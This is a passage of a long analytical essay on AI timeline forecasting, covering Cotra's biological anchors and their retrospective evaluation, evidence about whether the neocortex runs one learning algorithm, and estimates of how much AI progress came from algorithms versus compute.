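This is good evidence that a lifetime of brain-level computing was not enough with the methods of 2022. It doesn't refute Cotra's lifetime anchor, because she didn't expect one lifetime to be enough. She noted that GPT-3 had been trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text, and that DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar had played for 10,000 lifetimes. Babies may also be born with a head start from evolution, such as a readiness to recognise faces. She therefore guessed that training would take about 1,000 lifetimes, or 10²⁷ FLOP.

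She then raised the median to 10²⁸ FLOP for an economic reason. AlphaStar had cost about $1 million to train, and if transformative AI needed only a little more compute than AlphaStar, some company would probably have built it already and made a fortune. She therefore ruled out requirements below AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of those up to 10²⁷.

Developers will soon test these higher figures, if they haven't already. In September 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative began asking forecasters whether anyone would train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027 (*Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model*, 2025). Epoch AI finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would follow Grok 4 by about five months, and one of 10²⁸ by a little under two years. Companies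 often keep these totals secret, so the public may not learn when a run reaches these levels.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, thought the whole method was a mistake. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, made the case in a series of imaginary conversations, beginning with one between himself and Moravec in 1988. He argued that the date of AGI depends on three things:

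1. How much computing power is available each year.
2. How fast people's knowledge of how to build a mind grows.
3. How much computing power they would need at each level of knowledge.

Forecasters can extrapolate the first from a graph. The second is much harder to measure, and almost nothing is known about the third. Suppose people with a deep understanding of intelligence could train an AGI with 10²² FLOP, while people with today's understanding would need 10³⁵. A perfect forecast of chip prices would then be of little use unless forecasters also knew how quickly understanding will improve.

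Yudkowsky compared the problem to his joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the disaster would happen without knowing the minimum IQ today.

He was also confident that a machine could match the brain with less computing power. Most neurons fire fewer than 200 times a second, so the brain has to do an enormous number of operations in parallel. A chip can do a billion steps in sequence each second, and some problems take far less computation when solved that way.

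Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, replied that Cotra's report was about bounds on when transformative AI will arrive. It estimates when one expensive method, training a huge network with something like present techniques, would become affordable. If somebody finds a cheaper method first, transformative AI will come sooner. On this reading, the report gives a soft upper limit on the date, and that limit doesn't depend on knowing which method will succeed. Cotra had made the same point herself.

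Yudkowsky had anticipated this answer. The limit holds only if the expensive method works at all, and he suspected that a much larger GPT would not get far beyond GPT-3's level. That guess was wrong, which supports Karnofsky's side, but only partly, because the systems that far surpassed GPT-3 also used methods that GPT-3 didn't.

If 2050 is an upper limit, as Karnofsky's defence holds, an early arrival can't count against the forecast, but 2050 is then not the most likely date either. Cotra considered this reading but treated her result as a rough central estimate, because she thought unforeseen obstacles might balance the routes that need less computing power. As a central estimate, it is open to Yudkowsky's objection about unknown knowledge.

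The two also disagreed about the record of such forecasts. Yudkowsky cited "Platt's law", the observation that people always predict AI about 30 years ahead, and pointed out that Cotra's median was also about 30 years away. Karnofsky answered that past forecasts fit the law only loosely, and that forecasters might have been right to keep saying "a few decades" over a period of decades.

### The forecast after six years

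In 2023 Tom Davidson revised Cotra's model for Open Philanthropy. His best guess was that AI that could do all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that could readily do 20% of them, weighted by their economic value in 2020. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. In his model, AI that can do part of AI research speeds up the rest, which brought the median date forward from 2053 to 2043.

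Since then, many forecasts have moved earlier still. In a February retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) asked why Cotra's date now seemed about 20 years too late when so many of her assumptions had proved accurate. She had expected progress to come mainly from scale, and her forecasts of rising spending and the falling price of computation were close. He answered that effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year, against a forecast of 3.6-fold, and that algorithms had improved threefold a year instead of the 1.3-fold she assumed.

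Alexander describes the gap between the AI of 2020 and AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. At a yearly growth factor of g, closing that gap takes 12 ÷ log₁₀ g years, so a small difference in g can lengthen or shorten that time by years.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Source of the figure | Years to grow a trillionfold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Davidson's original model | 30 |
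| 3.6-fold | Alexander's figure for the forecasts | 22 |
| 10.7-fold | Alexander's figure for actual growth | 12 |
| 15-fold | Epoch AI's fivefold for physical compute, times 3 for algorithms | 10 |

The 3.6 is probably a mistake. Alexander also uses it for the actual growth of physical compute, which he multiplies by 3.0 to get 10.7. His data come from John Crox's 2025 report card on Davidson's model, which gives the model's original growth rate as about 2.5-fold and the observed rate as about 12-fold. Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 also multiply to about 2.4-fold. Thirty years from 2020 is 2050, her median, while 22 years is 2042. The match is rough, because she expected faster growth before 2025 and limits on growth later, but it suggests that the forecast missed by more than Alexander reports.

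The correction also changes how much of the shortfall is due to slow algorithmic progress. Measured in orders of magnitude, the share is about three quarters if the forecast is 3.6, but a little under 60% if it is 2.5. With the 2.5 forecast, the rest comes from physical compute. Part of that is due to developers running their computers for longer on each training run, which neither Cotra nor Davidson had included.

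Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her main evidence was a study of image recognition in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, which means efficiency improved about 1.7-fold a year. She assumed a slower rate because she thought progress on narrow tests might exaggerate progress towards transformative AI. That adjustment explains a little under a third of her error about algorithms, and the rest came from using image recognition as a guide to language models. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, with two more years of data, correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. He also criticised the use of single numbers for such quantities in the model, which made its results look more certain than they were.

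Alexander adds that Davidson's model, rerun with up-to-date numbers, gives AGI in 2030, in line with what many people in AI now expect. But updating the growth rates alone moved the date from about 2040 to late 2034. The model reached 2030 only after Crox also cut the compute required for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. He based that cut not on any measurement of the brain but on his judgment that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. He thought anything from 1% to 10% was possible.

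### Whether the anchors did any work

Critics of the retrospective mainly complained that the biological anchors had contributed nothing to the hard part of the forecast, which was estimating how much compute transformative AI needs. Later forecasters who praised the model kept its method of projecting compute but replaced the anchors with their own estimates. The critics singled out the evolution anchor, which consists mostly of computation by worms and has no clear bearing on how much computation an AI developer needs. Averaging several estimates reduces random errors, but it can't help if the method that produced them is unrelated to the answer.

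Alexander's defence is that the extreme anchors cancel out. If you keep only the medium-horizon anchor, which he finds the most plausible, the forecast barely changes. He also thinks the choice of horizon matters little over a distance of twelve orders of magnitude. This second claim is hard to accept, because the short-horizon and long-horizon medians are seven orders of magnitude apart, more than half of that distance. Crossing those seven orders takes seven years at 10.7-fold growth a year, and almost 18 at 2.5-fold. Faster growth reduces the effect of any error about the brain, but the error can still be large.

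He also considers the shortest horizons ruled out, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and are moving on to tasks that take hours. But Cotra's horizon describes the examples used in training, and a model may learn from short examples and then carry out long tasks. She gave several ways this could happen, including teaching a model short steps of reasoning that it could chain together, much as reasoning models now do.

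The anchors are also hard to prove wrong. If effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year from GPT-3, it would have reached the lifetime anchor's median in 2024 and would reach the evolution anchor's median in 2037. Transformative AI arriving at any time between those dates would be close to at least one anchor. An arrival in 2027 would fit the short-horizon anchor and an arrival in 2030 would fit the genome anchor, but neither would show that the brain or the genome explained the timing.

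The critics are therefore right that the successes Alexander describes belong to the half of Cotra's model that projects the growth of compute. She was right that compute would matter and that its growth could be projected, but neither claim depends on measurements of the brain. We don't yet know whether her anchors were good estimates, because nobody has built the system whose training compute they were meant to predict.

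Alexander and his critics disagree about whether anyone has already discovered a new approach to AI, which Yudkowsky expected to happen before the 2050s. Alexander thinks no one has, and treats the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 as a change in the existing trend. The critics reply that reasoning is the kind of discovery Yudkowsky had in mind. Their evidence is that each earlier GPT used about 100 times the training compute of the one before, while GPT-5 was a large improvement over GPT-4 even though it probably used less than ten times as much.

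### Moravec and Kurzweil by the same standard

Alexander judged Cotra's date against what people now expect, because the real date is still unknown. He puts the current range between the late 2020s and the 2040s, but the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey still expected AGI in 2050, if it came this century. A fairer test separates the computing that each forecaster predicted, which people can check now, from the date they gave for AI. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives the dates for AGI.

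| Forecast | Computing power | Date for AGI | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | Supercomputers at 10¹³ operations a second by about 2010 | 2010 | Computing right, AI wrong |
| Moravec, 1998–99 | 10¹⁴ instructions a second for $1,000 in the 2020s | 2040 | Computing nearly right, AI open |
| Kurzweil, about 2000 | 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second for $1,000 around 2023 | Late 2020s | Computing far too high, AI open |
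| Cotra, 2020 | Effective compute growing about 2.4-fold a year after 2025 | 2050 | Growth far too low, AI open |

Moravec's 1988 forecast, which Yudkowsky used as his example, is the clearest failure. Supercomputers reached Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed on time, but no general intelligence followed. Cotra's method explains part of this, because Moravec had counted the computation needed to run a mind, not to train one. Karnofsky judged the forecast more generously. In 2021 he thought transformative AI would probably come around 2060, but he still found Moravec's guess of 2010 to 2020 impressive compared with the usual view that transformative AI was not worth thinking about.

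Moravec's later hardware forecast was remarkably accurate for one made 25 years in advance. By 2023 the RTX 4090, the gaming card in Byrnes's estimate, came within 20% of the predicted speed for somewhat more than $1,000. But Moravec had expected AI to be developed only once computers were cheap. Companies now spend billions of dollars on a single AI system, because they can run millions of copies of a model once it is trained.

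Kurzweil, by contrast, was too optimistic about hardware. The same gaming card was about 240 times slower than the brain-equivalent machine he had expected to cost $1,000. Low-precision arithmetic narrows that gap but doesn't close it. Yet his date for AI, which he based on such cheap hardware, is now close to what many researchers expect, and it will have been right if AGI arrives before 2030.

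## Whether the brain runs one learning algorithm

Even a perfect estimate of the brain's computing power would not show how the brain learns. Supporters of a master algorithm have a separate argument based on the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain that people need for language, planning and most perception. If one learning procedure produces all of those abilities in people, one might do the same in a machine.

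### Mountcastle's hypothesis

Vernon Mountcastle, a neurophysiologist at Johns Hopkins University, discovered in the 1950s that neurons in the cortex are arranged in small, repeating vertical columns. In 1978 he proposed that these columns process their input in much the same way throughout the neocortex. The Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle* quotes him as writing that there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex", and nothing intrinsically sensory about the sensory cortex. On this view, an area handles vision because it receives signals from the eyes, and it would have handled sound if the signals had come from the ears.

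Jeff Hawkins, who invented the PalmPilot pocket computer before turning to brain theory, popularized the idea in his 2004 book *On Intelligence*. He described Mountcastle as having found a common algorithm, but "algorithm" was Hawkins's word. The Information Philosopher points out that Mountcastle claimed only a similar kind of processing. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research group, later taught the "one learning algorithm" hypothesis to many machine-learning students.

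In *A lightly-edited email conversation between Adam Marblestone and Holden Karnofsky* (2016), Marblestone distinguished three things that areas of the cortex might share. They might share a computation, so that they process signals in the same way from moment to moment. They might share only a learning rule, so that experience changes their connections in the same way but leaves them doing different things. Or they might share only a format for exchanging signals. He thought a shared format was the most plausible and a shared computation the least.

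One learning rule can produce different computations. Suppose two artificial neurons each receive a pair of numbers, multiply each number by a weight and add the results. All the weights start at zero. After every mistake, each neuron changes each weight in proportion to the error and to the number that weight multiplies. A neuron trained to give the sum of the two numbers ends up with weights of 1 and 1, while one trained to give the first number minus the second ends up with 1 and −1. Domingos's thesis needs only a shared learning rule, so finding that two areas of the cortex compute different things would not refute it.

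### Ferrets that saw with their auditory cortex

The most famous evidence comes from Mriganka Sur's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Signals from the eyes and ears normally reach the cortex through separate relay stations in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. The researchers cut the connections from the ears to their relay station in newborn ferrets. Fibres from the eyes then grew into that station, which passed visual signals to the auditory cortex.

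The auditory cortex normally contains a one-dimensional map of sound, arranged from low pitch to high. *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex* (Roe, Pallas and colleagues, 1990) found that the rewired cortex contained a two-dimensional map of what the animal saw.

In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) then showed ferrets stripes at different angles. Many cells in the normal visual cortex respond best to stripes at one angle, and cells in the rewired auditory cortex were just as selective, but their layout was less orderly. In the visual cortex, cells that prefer different angles are arranged around central points like the colours on a colour wheel. The three normal ferrets had about 4.5 of these "pinwheels" per square millimetre of visual cortex, while the four rewired ferrets had 1.1 in their auditory cortex.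 The wiring within the cortex had also changed. When the researchers injected a dye to trace connections to a single spot, they found about 12 clusters of cells in both the visual cortex and the rewired auditory cortex, but only four in normal auditory cortex.

Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) describes another experiment, which tested whether the ferrets experienced these signals as sight. The researchers rewired only one side of the brain. They trained the ferrets to go left when they saw a light with the normal side and right when they heard a sound. Then they showed a light to the rewired side, and the ferrets went left, as they did for lights on the normal side. When the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets became much worse at detecting these lights but could still detect sounds.

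The rewired ferrets could also tell wide stripes from narrow ones, though they could not see stripes as fine as normal ferrets can. Not all of the order in their new visual system came from learning. Sur's laboratory later found that a chemical gradient already present in the auditory relay station guided the incoming fibres into place.

Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, object that detecting a light does not require the new map of angles, so the behavioural test didn't show that the ferrets used it. They also note that the auditory and visual cortex already have similar basic circuits, and that nobody knows what would have happened if the visual signals had gone to the prefrontal cortex, which has a different structure. They conclude that both sensory areas can apply a generic operation to whatever signals arrive. They are arguing against the idea that any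 piece of cortex can take on any job, and the ferret results give that idea little support. But their generic operation is close to what Mountcastle proposed, at least for the areas that first receive signals from the senses.

### The visual cortex of blind people

People who are blind from birth provide a natural version of the experiment, because their visual cortex never receives its usual input. In many of them, the visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille or listen to speech. Researchers can test whether this activity is useful by briefly disrupting it with magnetic pulses through the skull. *Transcranial brain stimulation* describes a classic study in which the pulses disrupted Braille reading in blind people but did not affect sighted people reading raised Roman letters by touch. *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* reports that an expert blind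 reader lost the ability to read Braille after a stroke damaged her visual cortex on both sides.

But the visual cortex may not have learned anything new. In *Rapid and Reversible Recruitment of Early Visual Cortex for Touch*, sighted volunteers wore a blindfold for five days while they learned Braille. On the fifth day, magnetic pulses over the visual cortex made it harder for them to tell Braille characters apart. A day after the blindfold came off, the pulses no longer had any effect, although the volunteers had kept their skill. New long-distance connections could hardly have grown and vanished so quickly, so signals from touch probably already had a route into the visual cortex. Makin and Krakauer think that blindness likewise strengthens inputs that sighted people already have. They add that the effects of magnetic pulses can spread to other parts of the brain, which makes it difficult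 to tell which area the task depended on.

Many visual areas also keep their speciality without sight. The area that responds to visual motion in sighted people responds to moving sounds and touches in blind people. This suggests that the areas differ from the start in what they do best or in which other areas they connect to.

Language and arithmetic are harder to explain in this way, because neither is much like seeing. In people blind from birth, parts of the visual cortex respond more strongly when sentences have more complicated grammar and when mathematical problems are harder. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, accept that Makin and Krakauer's strict standard for reorganisation is reasonable, but doubt that stronger versions of existing inputs can explain responses that vary with task difficulty. The responses to language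 and mathematics also tend to be stronger or more specialised in people born blind than in people who lost their sight as adults, which suggests that early experience matters.

An experiment from January 2026 found that some functions move to other brain areas in blind people. In sighted readers, an area specialised for written words helps distinguish "b" from "d", even though the letters are mirror images. *Repetition Suppression for Mirror Images of Objects and Not Braille Letters* (2026) reports that in blind Braille readers, this area still took part in reading whole words, but other regions distinguished the mirror-image letters and it did not.

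These findings are consistent with a cortex whose areas start with different connections and strengths but can learn a wide range of tasks. One shared learning rule would explain that range, but so would several rules that each worked on many kinds of signal.

### What the genome has room for

Another argument for general learning starts from the gap that Kurzweil noticed between the size of the genome and that of a full description of the brain. The genome's 750 million bytes amount to 6 billion bits, while the brain has something like 100 trillion synapses. To specify one of them, the genome would have to pick out a target from about 100 billion neurons, which takes 37 bits:

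10¹⁴ synapses × 37 bits ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

This is about 600,000 times what the genome could hold even if it contained nothing else. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026), Byrnes applies the same reasoning to the cerebellum, which contains about 50 billion tiny cells that mix incoming signals. He thinks each cell receives a random selection of nearby signals. In the corresponding part of a fruit fly's brain, the wiring differs even between genetically identical flies. If the wiring is random, the cells that receive the mixed signals can't do anything useful with them until they learn which mixtures matter.

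The genome is too small to list every connection in the brain, but it doesn't need to. A short rule such as "connect to every cell of type B within a tenth of a millimetre" can specify billions of connections. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador made this point in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019) and reached nearly the opposite conclusion from people who cite the genome's limited size as evidence for general learning. He argued that most animal behaviour comes from inborn wiring, which evolution has compressed into rules short enough to fit in the genome, and that clever learning algorithms explain much less of it. Spiders, for example, can hunt as soon as they hatch, and foals can walk within hours of birth.

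The genome is also large enough for more than one learning algorithm. A thousand-line computer program takes up about 40,000 bytes, so one per cent of the genome could store nearly 200 such programs. The comparison is rough, since DNA is nothing like computer code, but it shows that a lack of space would not have limited evolution to one algorithm.

### Differences between areas

The cortex is less uniform than it first appears. Most of it has six layers of cells, but some evolutionarily older parts have three, and the visual cortex of primates has more than six. Areas also differ in the thickness of their layers and the shapes of their neurons. One widely used map divides the human cortex into 180 areas. In 2023 Nikolas Jorstad and colleagues compared gene activity in individual cells from eight areas of the human cortex. They found largely the same kinds of cell in all eight, but in different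 proportions, and the visual cortex had some distinctive types.

Gary Marcus, Marblestone and the computer scientist Thomas Dean questioned the idea that the cortex works the same way throughout in a 2014 essay in *Science*. They suggested that the cortex contains a variety of elementary computations, which its areas combine in different ways. Marblestone later compared these areas to a hand and a foot, which clearly resemble each other but do different jobs, because evolution often copies a structure and then modifies the copy. The modifications in the cortex could be too subtle for current methods to detect.

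Byrnes interprets the same differences as different settings of one algorithm. He points out that three-layered cortex changes into six-layered cortex gradually, through intermediate forms. An engineer can add units to a neural network a few at a time and it will be able to learn at every stage, whereas nobody could change a program that sorts lists into one that solves logic puzzles in small steps and have a useful program at every stage. The gradual change in anatomy is a good reason to think that neighbouring types of cortex are related, but it is only indirect evidence about what the tissue computes.

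A detailed wiring map could help settle the question. When Marblestone wrote to Karnofsky in 2016, no such map spanned multiple areas of the cortex. In April 2025, the MICrONS project published one for a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, with about half a billion synapses. Neurons that responded to similar images tended to connect with one another, both within an area and between neighbouring areas. That suggests a shared wiring rule, but every area in the map handles vision. A comparison with areas that handle something else, such as planning or movement, would be more informative.

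### Specialised structures and inborn behaviour

Even if the cortex were perfectly uniform, the brain would not run a single algorithm, because it has many other parts. The basal ganglia help it choose actions and learn from reward. The hippocampus is important for memory and navigation, and the thalamus directs signals over long distances. Marblestone told Karnofsky that the brain might have 20 or 30 basic algorithms, which he called a small number because researchers could hope to understand them all.

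Some of these parts work without any learning. Mice run from an expanding dark shape overhead, which usually means an approaching bird, because a brainstem circuit that detects the shape connects directly to a circuit for running away. Transformer notes that babies only minutes old prefer to look at blobs arranged like a face.

Inborn behaviour counts against a general learner in the cortex only if the cortex produces it. Byrnes cites work by Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph, who argue that the cortex doesn't control the movements of a newborn's eyes, face, head or limbs, but gains that control slowly over the first year and beyond. He also warns that experiments on babies are easy to misread. Babies stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music, so a newborn who does it in response to an adult doing the same may not be imitating, though two well-known books present this imitation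 as fact. Behaviour seen at three months may also have been learned, since a baby has by then been awake for about 4 million seconds.

### A general learner with an inborn teacher

Byrnes combines the general learner and the inborn circuits in one theory. He divides the brain into two systems:

- The learning subsystem includes the cortex, the cerebellum and the striatum (the largest part of the basal ganglia). It makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume. At first its output is useless, and it becomes useful only through learning.
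- The steering subsystem consists mainly of the brainstem and the hypothalamus, a small region that controls hunger, temperature and other basic needs. It works from birth, produces inborn reactions, and sends the learning subsystem rewards and other training signals.

The learning subsystem's learning rules and large-scale wiring are inborn, so it is not a blank slate. The theory also doesn't require a single learning algorithm. Byrnes writes that 50,000 different algorithms in different parts of the cortex would still count as learning from scratch, though he strongly believes that the cortex uses roughly one. He expects the striatum and the cerebellum to each have their own algorithm.

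*Two subsystems* (revised 2026) uses the theory to explain why people and squirrels learn such different things with similar kinds of cortex. To simplify, a person's steering subsystem might give a reward for gaining social status, while a squirrel's gives one for burying nuts. The theory also explains why the brain has two systems for vision. The visual cortex might learn to recognise an approaching bird, but the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will represent the bird, so it can't connect those neurons to an escape reaction. The brainstem therefore needs a simple visual system of its own.

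The same difficulty affects rewards for anything abstract. People laugh at jokes, even though the steering subsystem contains no concept of a joke. Byrnes proposes, as Marblestone explains in Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, that part of the learning subsystem learns to predict the steering subsystem's reactions. A baby laughs when something mildly alarming happens in a safe situation, such as being tickled. The predictor gradually learns which patterns of activity in the cortex come before laughter. As the child's ideas become more complex, the predictor can connect the same reaction to situations that the brain did not evolve to handle, such as hearing a pun.

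Byrnes argues that human intelligence requires a general learning algorithm, because inborn circuits could never contain what a person knows about physics or the law. To support this, Byrnes compares species. The part of the brain that contains the cortex and striatum makes up 87% of brain volume in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 51% in chickens and 22% in frogs.

But the algorithm is not sufficient, because something has to determine what it learns about. Byrnes thinks a general learner needs inborn curiosity, at least early on, and that curiosity alone might not be enough. A curious machine could spend forever finding deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds and ignore people. Babies avoid this partly because their brainstems direct their attention to faces and speech. Other drives, such as sympathy or a fear of spiders, are probably not necessary for intelligence.

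Marblestone finds the theory persuasive but says its details are far from proven. In a 2023 atlas of the mouse brain, a disproportionate number of cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This is what one would expect if most of the brain's special-purpose design had evolved in the steering subsystem, leaving the cortex to learn. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of neuron that release dopamine, a chemical involved in reward, and these send signals to different compartments of the fly's learning centre. This suggests that even a small brain uses many separate training signals. Neither finding shows that the cortex has one learning rule, because an area with few cell types could still use them in several ways. Byrnes says he is confident mostly because he has been able to explain many facts about the brain by assuming the theory, but other researchers can't easily check that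 kind of evidence.

### One method, many tasks

Machines provide the clearest proof that a single way of learning can produce very different abilities. The table describes three examples.

| Method | What it has learned | What its designers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) | The exact rules, a way of searching ahead, and a reward for winning |
| DreamerV3 | More than 150 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and Minecraft | The simulated worlds and a reward for each task |
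| Transformers trained by backpropagation | Text, images, music and the control of robots | The data, a way to divide it into tokens, the training objective and later rewards |

DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, came closest to using one method without adjustment. It learns a model of its surroundings and practises inside that model, and its designers used the same settings for every task. It was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft without learning from human players. But it had to learn each domain from scratch, as AlphaZero did with each game. Transformers can go further, because a single trained model can handle text, images and code.

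These successes make a shared learning rule in the cortex more believable, since they show that one rule can learn both vision and language. They don't show that the cortex uses the same rule as the machines. The machines learn by backpropagation, which sends errors backwards through a network using the same connection strengths that carried the signals forwards, and real neurons have no known way to do this. Researchers have proposed many substitutes that might work in a brain, but they don't know which, if any, the brain uses.

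In all three cases, people did the job that Byrnes gives to the steering subsystem. In Minecraft, a player has to cut wood, make tools and dig for iron before mining a diamond. An agent rewarded only for the diamond would have had to do all this by luck before it could learn anything. DreamerV3 instead received a point for reaching each of 12 milestones that people had chosen along the way to the diamond.

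## How much progress came from computing power and how much from new ideas

AlphaZero, DreamerV3 and the transformer were new ideas, but none would have achieved much on the computers of the 1990s. The dispute over scaling depends partly on how much of AI's progress came from computing power and how much from ideas. If nearly all of it came from computing power, buying more may be enough to keep it going, but if most of it came from ideas, progress could slow when researchers run short of them.

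### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers try to separate the effect of new ideas from that of computing power by tracking how much training compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. If the compute needed falls from 100 units to 25, methods have become four times as efficient, and a developer who still uses 100 units has four times the effective compute. Better training data also reduces the compute needed, so estimates of "algorithmic progress" usually include its effect.

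In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI applied this method to AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. They found that by 2019 a developer could match AlexNet's performance with 44 times less compute. This result led Cotra to expect slow progress in algorithms.

Language models improved faster. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, based on 231 models, estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year. According to the same research, the total gain between 2012 and 2023 was about 22,000-fold.

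Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about sixfold a year, using a method that puts many tests on one scale so that researchers can compare models that never took the same test. Anson Ho reviewed the evidence in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 Epoch AI newsletter, and guessed tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between 2 and 50. The highest recent estimate, about 60-fold, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

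The estimates differ so much partly because the data are poor. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and models soon get nearly everything right on any one test, which makes long-term comparisons difficult. Drawing a line through the few models that reached a given score with less and less compute can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million, in a year. Another approach is to fit a statistical model to all the data, but Ho's own version assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this could have made progress look up to nine times faster than it was.

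MIRI's figure also measures catch-up progress. It tracks the model that reached each level of ability with the least computing power, and reaching a level is easier once someone else has shown how. The leaders themselves could be improving much more slowly.

### Methods that work better at larger scale

All these estimates treat a better method as saving the same proportion of compute in every training run. Many methods save little in small runs and a great deal in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. It concerns mixture of experts, the design that lets Kimi K2 use only a small part of its parameters for each token. Suppose this design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. If the gain rises steadily in between,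 the savings are:

| Compute with the old method | Gain in efficiency | Compute with the new method |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.1-fold | 9.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| 10²² FLOP | 1.8-fold | 5.4 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.1-fold | 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 4-fold | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

Suppose a laboratory discovers the design when its largest runs use 10²⁰ FLOP, and nobody has another idea after that. If training compute grows fivefold a year, runs will reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about seven years. Researchers who compare each year's models with the old method will find that efficiency keeps improving by about 20% a year, even though the only discovery came at the start. They will find no progress if they use the new method as the baseline instead.

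### What the transformer contributed

Most of the real progress may have happened this way. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by testing individual improvements. They took a small transformer, changed one component at a time, such as the method for tracking word order or adjusting the weights, and measured how much compute the network needed to reach the same loss. Most changes made less than a twofold difference to the compute needed.

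The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together, including the gain from the transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the older design that reads text one token at a time. Combining the changes in one network produced only a 7.9-fold improvement.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size, with the LSTMs reaching about 20 million parameters and the transformers about 29 million. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The later improvements to the transformer instead saved about the same proportion of compute at every size tested.

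The gain from balancing parameters and data better also depends on scale. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most extra compute on more parameters, a mistake that came partly from studying small models. Chinchilla's developers corrected it in 2022. The old and new rules give similar results in small training runs but diverge in large ones.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the scale of notable models in 2023, about 10²² FLOP.

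| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold |
| Better balance of parameters and data | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold |
| All together | about 3,360-fold |

The transformer and the better balance account for 88% of the total, measured in orders of magnitude. The same set of improvements might yield only about a 20-fold gain in a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP. That is less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

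The 352 figure is extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude, because the LSTM runs all used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. The totals are sensitive to such choices. Ho's newsletter, which discusses an earlier version of the study, reports a gain of more than 20,000-fold at 10²³ FLOP. LSTMs might also do better with the years of tuning that transformers have had. But when the researchers made the difference in scaling between the two designs 25% larger or smaller, the transformer and the better balance still accounted for most of the gain.

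If this is roughly right, progress can't be divided cleanly between compute and ideas, because the benefit of each depended on the other. The transformer would have been a modest improvement without bigger computers, and bigger computers would have achieved much less with LSTMs.

Both sides of the scaling dispute can still find support here. Critics can point out that one architectural change mattered more than everything else combined, so the next large gain may require another new architecture. Supporters can reply that researchers mostly needed to find one good architecture and then scale it. They can add that new ideas would be harder to recognise with too little compute, because the best ones may look unimpressive in small tests.

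Better data could explain much of the rest. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, came out almost six years after GPT-2. At Ho's rate of tenfold a year, its training should have been about a million times more efficient, yet the two models' designs are fairly similar. Ho thinks most of the difference may come from data. Developers once trained models on largely unfiltered web pages, but now they select text carefully and have other models write some of it. Gundlach and colleagues did not test data themselves. They judged from other research that it had improved efficiency at most about threefold, but called that estimate highly uncertain. Data written by models is hard to classify as either compute or ideas, since producing it takes a lot of compute and choosing what to produce takes skill.

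### Reasoning training as an idea

Gundlach and colleagues' analysis ends in 2023, before the first reasoning models. Ho and Arden Berg later estimated that early reasoning models gained as much on tests of science and mathematics as ordinary models would from ten times the pre-training compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes this improvement as equal to the one from the transformer, at least on some tests. The tenfold estimate doesn't count the extra compute a reasoning model uses for every answer.

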